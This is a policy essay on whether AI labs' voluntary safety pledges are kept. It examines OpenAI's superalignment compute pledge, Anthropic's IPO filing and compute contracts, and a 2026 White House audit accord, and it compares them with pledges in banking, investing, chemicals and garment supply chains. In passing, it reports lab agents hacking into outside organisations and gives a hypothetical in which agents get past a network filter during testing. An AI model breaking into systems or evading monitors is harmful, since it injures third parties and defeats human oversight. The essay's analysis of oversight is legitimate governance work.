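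The words "to date" fix the amount at a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a lab had secured 100 units of compute when it made the same promise. It must give its safety team 20 units, or 5 a year if it spreads them evenly over four years. If the lab uses 50 units in the first year and triples its use every year, the team's share falls from 10% to 3.3%, then 1.1%, then 0.4%. The lab would have kept its promise, but most people who remembered the 20% figure would think it had cheated. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, or say whether the total included chips it had ordered but not received.

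Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

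That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20% to AI safety over several years, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. It gave no figures. The reply is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the team and promised the compute to "this effort" in the same sentence. The announcement did say that OpenAI expected other teams to contribute, but "safety" is much broader than controlling superhuman AI. It could include filters that stop a chatbot from giving abusive answers, which OpenAI would need anyway to sell the product.

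The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. But on Kahn's evidence, it had failed to deliver what the team reasonably expected. Because the pledge included a number, the team's members could say what they were missing and a reporter could ask about it, but they still didn't get the chips.

### Anthropic's contracts before and after July 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised nothing about spending when they endorsed Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026, so no computing contract they signed afterwards breaches it. Their plans may still have changed after the endorsement, but without a control group it is hard to tell whether the endorsement was the cause. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was also 14 times what it had been a year earlier, which would have led almost any company to order more chips.

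On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as part of its plan to raise money on the stock market. Four days later, it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, pointed out that the company had also just raised $65 billion. Anthropic evidently saw no contradiction between wanting the option to pause and paying for rapid growth.

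The public prospectus followed on 26 October, with details of contracts that outsiders had previously known only in part.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Agreed before or after the endorsement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Before (April 2026) |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | A series of deals, May to October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Unclear |
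| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Unclear |
| Data-centre leases | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year terms | After (from about 30 September 2026) |

The amounts for Google and Microsoft come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

The SpaceX contracts grew the most visibly. Under the version SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December, according to the filing quoted in Hindustan Times (2026). Some of this increase may have come before the endorsement.

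The data-centre leases are better evidence because they came two months later, after Anthropic had publicly supported tools to slow frontier AI development. They are among its largest known purchases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as part of a new programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power, run the data centres and lease the compute to Anthropic. The company wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it, invest in it and compete with it.

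Totals from before and after July are hard to compare. In June, the investment firm InterCapital put Anthropic's disclosed commitments at about $145 billion, but it listed the company's Google chips by power consumption, without a price. In October, press estimates ranged from $475 billion to $807 billion. Much of the difference comes from contracts that already existed but hadn't been made public.

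The October estimates also count different things. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion in firm commitments since late 2025, and says the total could nearly double with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or is still planning. The $417 billion fits an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the $807 billion figure is MarketWatch's own calculation and includes spending that may never happen.

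Forlini dates the $417 billion to a deal signed on 31 December 2025, which would put all of it before the endorsement. If her total of $542 billion to $567 billion is complete, that date can't be right for the whole amount. The rest of her total is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and the SpaceX capacity starts well before then, so it must be part of the $417 billion. At least some of the $417 billion must therefore come from contracts signed in 2026.

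### What the contracts can tell us about pacing

A company that places large orders for chips may still intend to slow down. Anthropic uses the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and could also use them for safety research. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so a change of policy in July 2026 might not show up in its bills until 2027 or 2028.

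Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The breakdown doesn't separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, so an outsider couldn't use it to check a promise like OpenAI's, even if Anthropic had made one.

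The contracts do affect what a pause would cost. At the full rate, Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $1.4 billion for two weeks of compute whether or not it trained a model. But the company says its customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably sell much of the capacity freed by a short pause in training. A long pause would be more expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers could leave if no new ones appeared. Anthropic also needs to keep growing quickly to pay for its compute deals. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five with the biggest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

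### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in the prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take the same precautions. Sceptics make the same argument about competition, but here Anthropic is making it to potential investors. The warning commits Anthropic to very little, since the company says only that a slowdown "could" happen and doesn't estimate its size. Companies also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over false statements in it.

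Anthropic is equally cautious about whether its safety work will succeed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will identify the capabilities it should restrict. Anthropic also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

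Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not act alone on pacing. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but anything more has to apply across the industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is his summary, not the filing's wording, but it matches the scaling policy of February 2026, which already made the strictest measures depend on what competitors do.

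Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing doesn't say how much weight each should get, so directors could defend either a large safety budget or a much smaller one. Delaware law lets some shareholders sue if they think directors have ignored this duty, but judges give directors wide discretion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company doesn't assure investors that it will achieve its purpose.

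Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will elect most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out a management that spends too much or too little on safety. This weakens the sceptics' prediction that investors will make companies drop expensive promises, at least for Anthropic. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which would hurt Anthropic because it has so many chips to pay for.

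### OpenAI's plans through 2030

Someone could easily mistake OpenAI's reduced spending plans, an ordinary business decision, for the effect of a pledge. Altman had talked about commitments of around $1.4 trillion over eight years, and investors had been asking how OpenAI could pay that much. A few months later, in February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the real cut was probably smaller than it looks.

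This revision came five months before OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier. If it had come in August, people would have given the petition some of the credit. Later plans for the same years can be compared with the $600 billion, but a lower figure could equally result from cheaper chips or more cautious lenders. A higher figure wouldn't show that the endorsement had no effect, because OpenAI might have planned to spend even more without it. The total also doesn't show how much OpenAI will spend on safety.

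### Banks that promised net zero

In other industries, researchers have been able to compare companies that signed pledges with companies that didn't. The study most relevant to where the money goes is *Business as Usual* (2024) by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez. It covers banks that promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero, many of them through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021. The signers were supposed to set targets for the most polluting industries they lent to.

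The researchers used European credit records that banks must report to the authorities, covering loans in 19 countries. They compared how signers and non-signers changed their lending to similar companies after the signers made their commitments. Lending to the targeted industries fell among banks that had signed, but it fell about as much at other banks. The researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, that signers had cut lending to companies in those industries by more than 2.6% relative to non-signers.

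A bank might reasonably keep lending to a steel company and press it to pollute less. The researchers looked for this too, but found that the signers' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions. The banks did get better environmental ratings after signing.

Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró reached a different result in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*. They studied large loans that groups of banks make together, in many countries, and found that heavily polluting companies received less credit after their banks made climate commitments but didn't become noticeably cleaner. The two studies cover different borrowers and commitments, which may explain the disagreement. The European records include many smaller loans, so they are probably a better guide to a bank's overall lending.

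### Investors who signed the UN principles

Investors who sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, pledge to consider environmental, social and governance issues when they choose and manage investments. By 2021, more than 3,800 organisations had signed. Researchers can check whether a fund changed what it owns because many funds must publish their holdings and rating firms score the companies in them.

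In *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (2023), Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon compared actively managed US mutual funds before and after their managers signed, with funds from non-signers as a control group. They reported that the signers' funds attracted more money from investors, but that the ESG scores of their portfolios didn't improve on average.

Rajna Gibson Brandon and four colleagues found more encouraging results outside the United States in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022). Signers there held better-scoring portfolios than non-signers, while American signers did no better than other American investors. Selection may explain part of the difference, since a European fund that already invested this way had an easy reason to sign. The researchers also pointed to commercial motives and to uncertainty in America about whether fund managers may legally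 consider such issues. A better score also doesn't always mean better conduct, because rating firms often disagree about the same company.

### Chemical companies in Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to follow principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and other risks. For years the program had no outside audits and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

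Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using pollution reports that US law requires from factories. The data covered about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's pollution with the level expected for its size and industry. Members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly. King and Lenox suspected that poor performers had joined to share the other members' good reputation.

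In a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The reason is unclear. Members may have felt less pressure from regulators and neighbours after joining, but the method may also have missed some differences between the two groups.

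In a companion study, the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of about 69%. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, and everybody hears about it. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, often years later. Companies therefore had a much stronger reason of their own to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes.

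### How far these results apply to AI

The accident result fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations. If the chemical industry is a guide, pledges may help most with accidents like these, where the company would suffer too, and least with risks that fall mainly on everyone else. But an AI accident could harm far more people than the company could compensate, so its own losses may be too small to make it careful enough.

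Competition also affects banks and AI companies in similar ways. If a bank refuses a loan to an oil company, another bank can make it, and if Anthropic delays a model, its customers can use OpenAI's. The AI company probably loses more, because a delay affects the product that nearly all its customers pay for, whereas a large bank can turn down one borrower and keep thousands of others. Other things being equal, AI pledges should therefore have even less effect on spending than the banks' pledges had.

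Thousands of investors signed the UN principles, so each could assume that its own behaviour hardly mattered. By contrast, only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they watch each other closely. If three or four of them agreed on a spending rule they could check, each would quickly notice when another broke it. Competition law might obstruct such an agreement, and companies outside it could still catch up, but the thousands of investors never had this option. The small number of companies also makes the effect of signing much harder to measure, because there are so few similar non-signers to compare with.

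These studies were possible because banks, funds and factories had to report their loans, holdings and pollution. Nobody requires AI companies to publish how much compute they use for safety research. If regulators did, they would first have to define safety research, or companies would count ordinary product work as part of it. Regulators could then compare companies that had promised a share of their compute to safety research with companies that hadn't.

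## Do deadlines and outside auditors make a pledge hold?

The Seoul commitments had one clear deadline, for publishing a safety framework, and several companies published theirs just before it. Most other promises that AI companies have signed set no deadline, and hardly any involve an outsider checking the result. The six companies behind the White House accord promised an outside check on 29 September 2026 and agreed to a set of dates on 3 December.

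### One page and six companies

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies working on frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
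3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent gets past a network filter during training. The internal controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find the fault when it tests the controls. If the team misses the fault or keeps quiet about it, the auditor should tell the directors, who can overrule the managers running the training.

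The signers were the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Donald Trump signed too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

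Most of the text says what companies "should" do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The last sentence is firmer, saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires these controls and audits (quoted in Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). The signers therefore speak for their companies, unlike Amodei when he signed Pacing the Frontier. A company that refused to hire an auditor would be breaking its word, but one that kept putting it off could say it was still working on it, because the text sets no dates.

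The four layers don't go much further than what frontier AI companies had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

The accord contains no penalties, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". He didn't define the phrase, but judging by his other remarks that day, he seems to have meant that the companies had given their word in public, partly to him, and would be disgraced if they broke it. He stressed that "the biggest people in the world" had signed the document and that he had signed it as president. He also called it "almost like a constitution", an odd comparison since courts can enforce a constitution, and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

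In practice, the accord binds companies through their reputations, and the president's opinion of them matters a great deal. He can help a company or attack it, so companies have reason to want his goodwill, but he might not use that power to enforce the accord. Earlier in September, Trump had rebuked Amodei for pledging to slow frontier development. At the White House, he said Amodei "has been fantastic", although Amodei was still warning about "very real risks".

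The administration may have little interest in what the auditors find. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that after the signing, Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

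### The dates agreed on 3 December

On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
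- By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

If a company has no minimum standards on 1 February, it has missed a commitment, but if its board committee hasn't met, the company can say that it tried. The weakest wording therefore applies to the committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes its problems.

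These are also the White House's words, and the companies may describe their promises differently. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding" after the meeting but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. Both descriptions are fair, because the companies now have deadlines but still face no penalty.

The companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to check, which is slightly awkward. An auditor who starts early could help write better standards, but would then be judging her own work.

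### What outsiders will be able to check by February 2027

The table applies the three tests that Wang and colleagues recommended to the accord and its December dates.

| Clause | Is it precise? | Does it fit the company? | Could an outsider see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for internal controls by 31 December | The date is, the content isn't | Yes | Yes, if no announcement appears |
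| Have minimum internal standards by 31 January | The date is, the level isn't | Yes, if each company writes its own | Only if the company publishes them |
| Stop models from hacking other systems | Fairly, but it doesn't specify how | Less well if customers run the model themselves | Only if a victim or the company reports it |
| Form an internal team by 31 December | No size, budget or powers | Yes, and many companies already have one | Hardly, since a company can point to existing staff |
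| Hire an external auditor by 31 December | No rules on qualifications or access | Yes | Yes, if companies have to name the auditor |
| Have the auditor assess the controls | No date or method | Yes | No, because companies needn't publish the findings |
| Have a board committee review compliance by 31 January | The date is, but it is only an aim | Less well where the founder controls the board | Only if the company reports the meeting |
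| Fix the problems found | No deadline | Yes | Rarely |
| Meet other companies regularly to set standards | No | Yes, but it may raise competition-law problems | Partly, if the companies announce the meetings |

In February 2027, a journalist could ask all six companies who their auditor is, when they hired it and whether the board committee has met. She could also look for the announcements due in December. A company that wouldn't name its auditor might still have one, but its refusal would raise suspicion.

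A company can meet every deadline in its pledge without outsiders learning much about whether its models are safer. Suppose Example AI hires an auditor on 30 December. In January the auditor finds that the company's agents get past the network filter in 3 of every 100 test runs, and reports this to the board committee. The committee asks for a repair, and the managers schedule it for after the next launch. Example AI has met every deadline, but nobody outside the company except the auditor knows about the flaw.

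The board committee also makes less difference at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who insists on delaying a model. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the company may only need to add the accord to that committee's agenda.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers did not agree on a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

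Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors for these plants were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and their plants polluted less.

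The plants had outside auditors under both systems, so having an auditor wasn't enough. An AI auditor might find it even easier to be lenient, because a chimney reading can be checked against a legal limit, but the accord sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave before its controls count as failing.

Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. An agency could at least notice if an auditor approved everything. California has passed a law on standards for AI auditors.

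The choice of auditor has become political too. Trump officials have been suspicious of many safety reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slower AI development. Still, some of the likely reviewers had met the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the accord, according to Eastland. A company that wants to please the administration might prefer an accounting firm with no opinions about AI, though such a firm may have little experience of testing it.

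### Evaluators with "employee-like access"

Amodei and Altman had already promised oversight stronger than an ordinary audit. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of development, and support international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety.

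An ordinary auditor mostly sees what the company hands over. An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal incident reports, try a model before the safeguards are added, or hear from an engineer that a test had gone badly. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might have seen those warnings in time, while an auditor hired to check the monitoring software might never have asked about them.

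Employee-like access is an unclear standard for outside evaluators because employees differ a great deal in what they can see, from a recruiter to a head of security. Employees also have to keep secrets, and their employer can dismiss them. But an evaluator needs to be able to publish a warning, or at least take it to a regulator, without losing her access.

Little is publicly known about what the two companies have done since. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as a sign that the company stood by the pledge. The accord extended the idea to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but in a weaker form, since its "auditor or evaluator" doesn't need an employee's access. The CNA report on the December meeting doesn't name an auditor or evaluator at any of the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor without an employee's access, which would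 satisfy the accord but not their September pledge.

Coordinating on pace is harder because of competition law. Amodei has said that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" before the companies could discuss it. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings could be its most important part if it works as that waiver. The companies would be unwise to count on this, because a president's signature doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also warns that the meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns.

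### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited some of those factories for a voluntary scheme that Western brands used, but the scheme didn't cover the building's structure.

Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, including H&M. Independent engineers inspected the brands' suppliers and published their reports, and each factory got a timetable for repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, the brands had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. Unions had as many seats as brands on the steering committee, and they could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration. A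 court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.

The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands, whose names remain confidential, for failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time. Both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

The programme covered about 1,600 factories and more than two million workers. By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in their initial inspections, though most had fallen behind schedule at some point. The inspections didn't originally cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler exploded at one of the factories and killed more than ten people. Many factory owners resented the foreign inspectors. In 2020, after a long court dispute, the inspections passed to a new body in which the owners share control.

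Walmart and Gap refused to sign. Gap objected to the legal liability, and the two companies joined other North American brands in a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also published inspection results, but unions had no similar right to take its members to arbitration. In 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

This makes it hard to attribute the results to arbitration alone. Many factories supplied brands in both programmes, so the stricter agreement probably helped the Alliance's results too. But in both, outsiders could read the inspectors' findings, and a factory that refused repairs lost customers. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) tested one part of the Alliance's work in a randomised experiment with 84 factories. When the brands enforced a Bangladeshi law on worker safety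 committees, compliance rose and safety improved somewhat, with no sign of lower wages or fewer jobs.

The comparison with AI is limited in an important way, because the clothing brands were policing their suppliers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to police themselves. A brand can drop a dangerous factory and buy its shirts elsewhere, but an AI company that failed its audit would have to hold back its main product. The nearest equivalent to the brands would be a large customer, such as a bank or a government department, that refused to use a model without a satisfactory public audit. The factory inspectors also had an easier job than AI auditors do, since engineers broadly agree on how much weight a concrete column can carry.

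### The case for voluntary terms

Defenders of the White House accord can reply that the companies would never have signed anything like the Bangladesh agreement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly in AI. The models named in the July 2023 White House commitments are now far behind the frontier. Under the accord, companies can update their standards as models improve, and different auditors can try different methods while nobody knows which work best.

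This is a good reason to leave technical tests out of the text, but a weaker one for leaving out rules on publication or penalties, which don't depend on how models work. The Bangladesh agreement settled who would inspect the factories, who could read the reports and who would decide disputes, and its inspectors could still add boilers to their inspections later.

Companies may refuse to sign. Meta rejected the EU code, and Gap and Walmart stayed out of the Bangladesh agreement. Microsoft's name is missing even from the mild White House text, although nobody has said why. If Trump had insisted on published audits, he might have received fewer than six signatures.

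But more than 200 brands accepted strict terms after Rana Plaza, when unions and shoppers were pressing them to act. AI companies were also under pressure in September 2026, when three-quarters of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent major damage, according to The News International. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the White House could probably have asked at least those two for more. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. A law could also cover companies that preferred not to sign.
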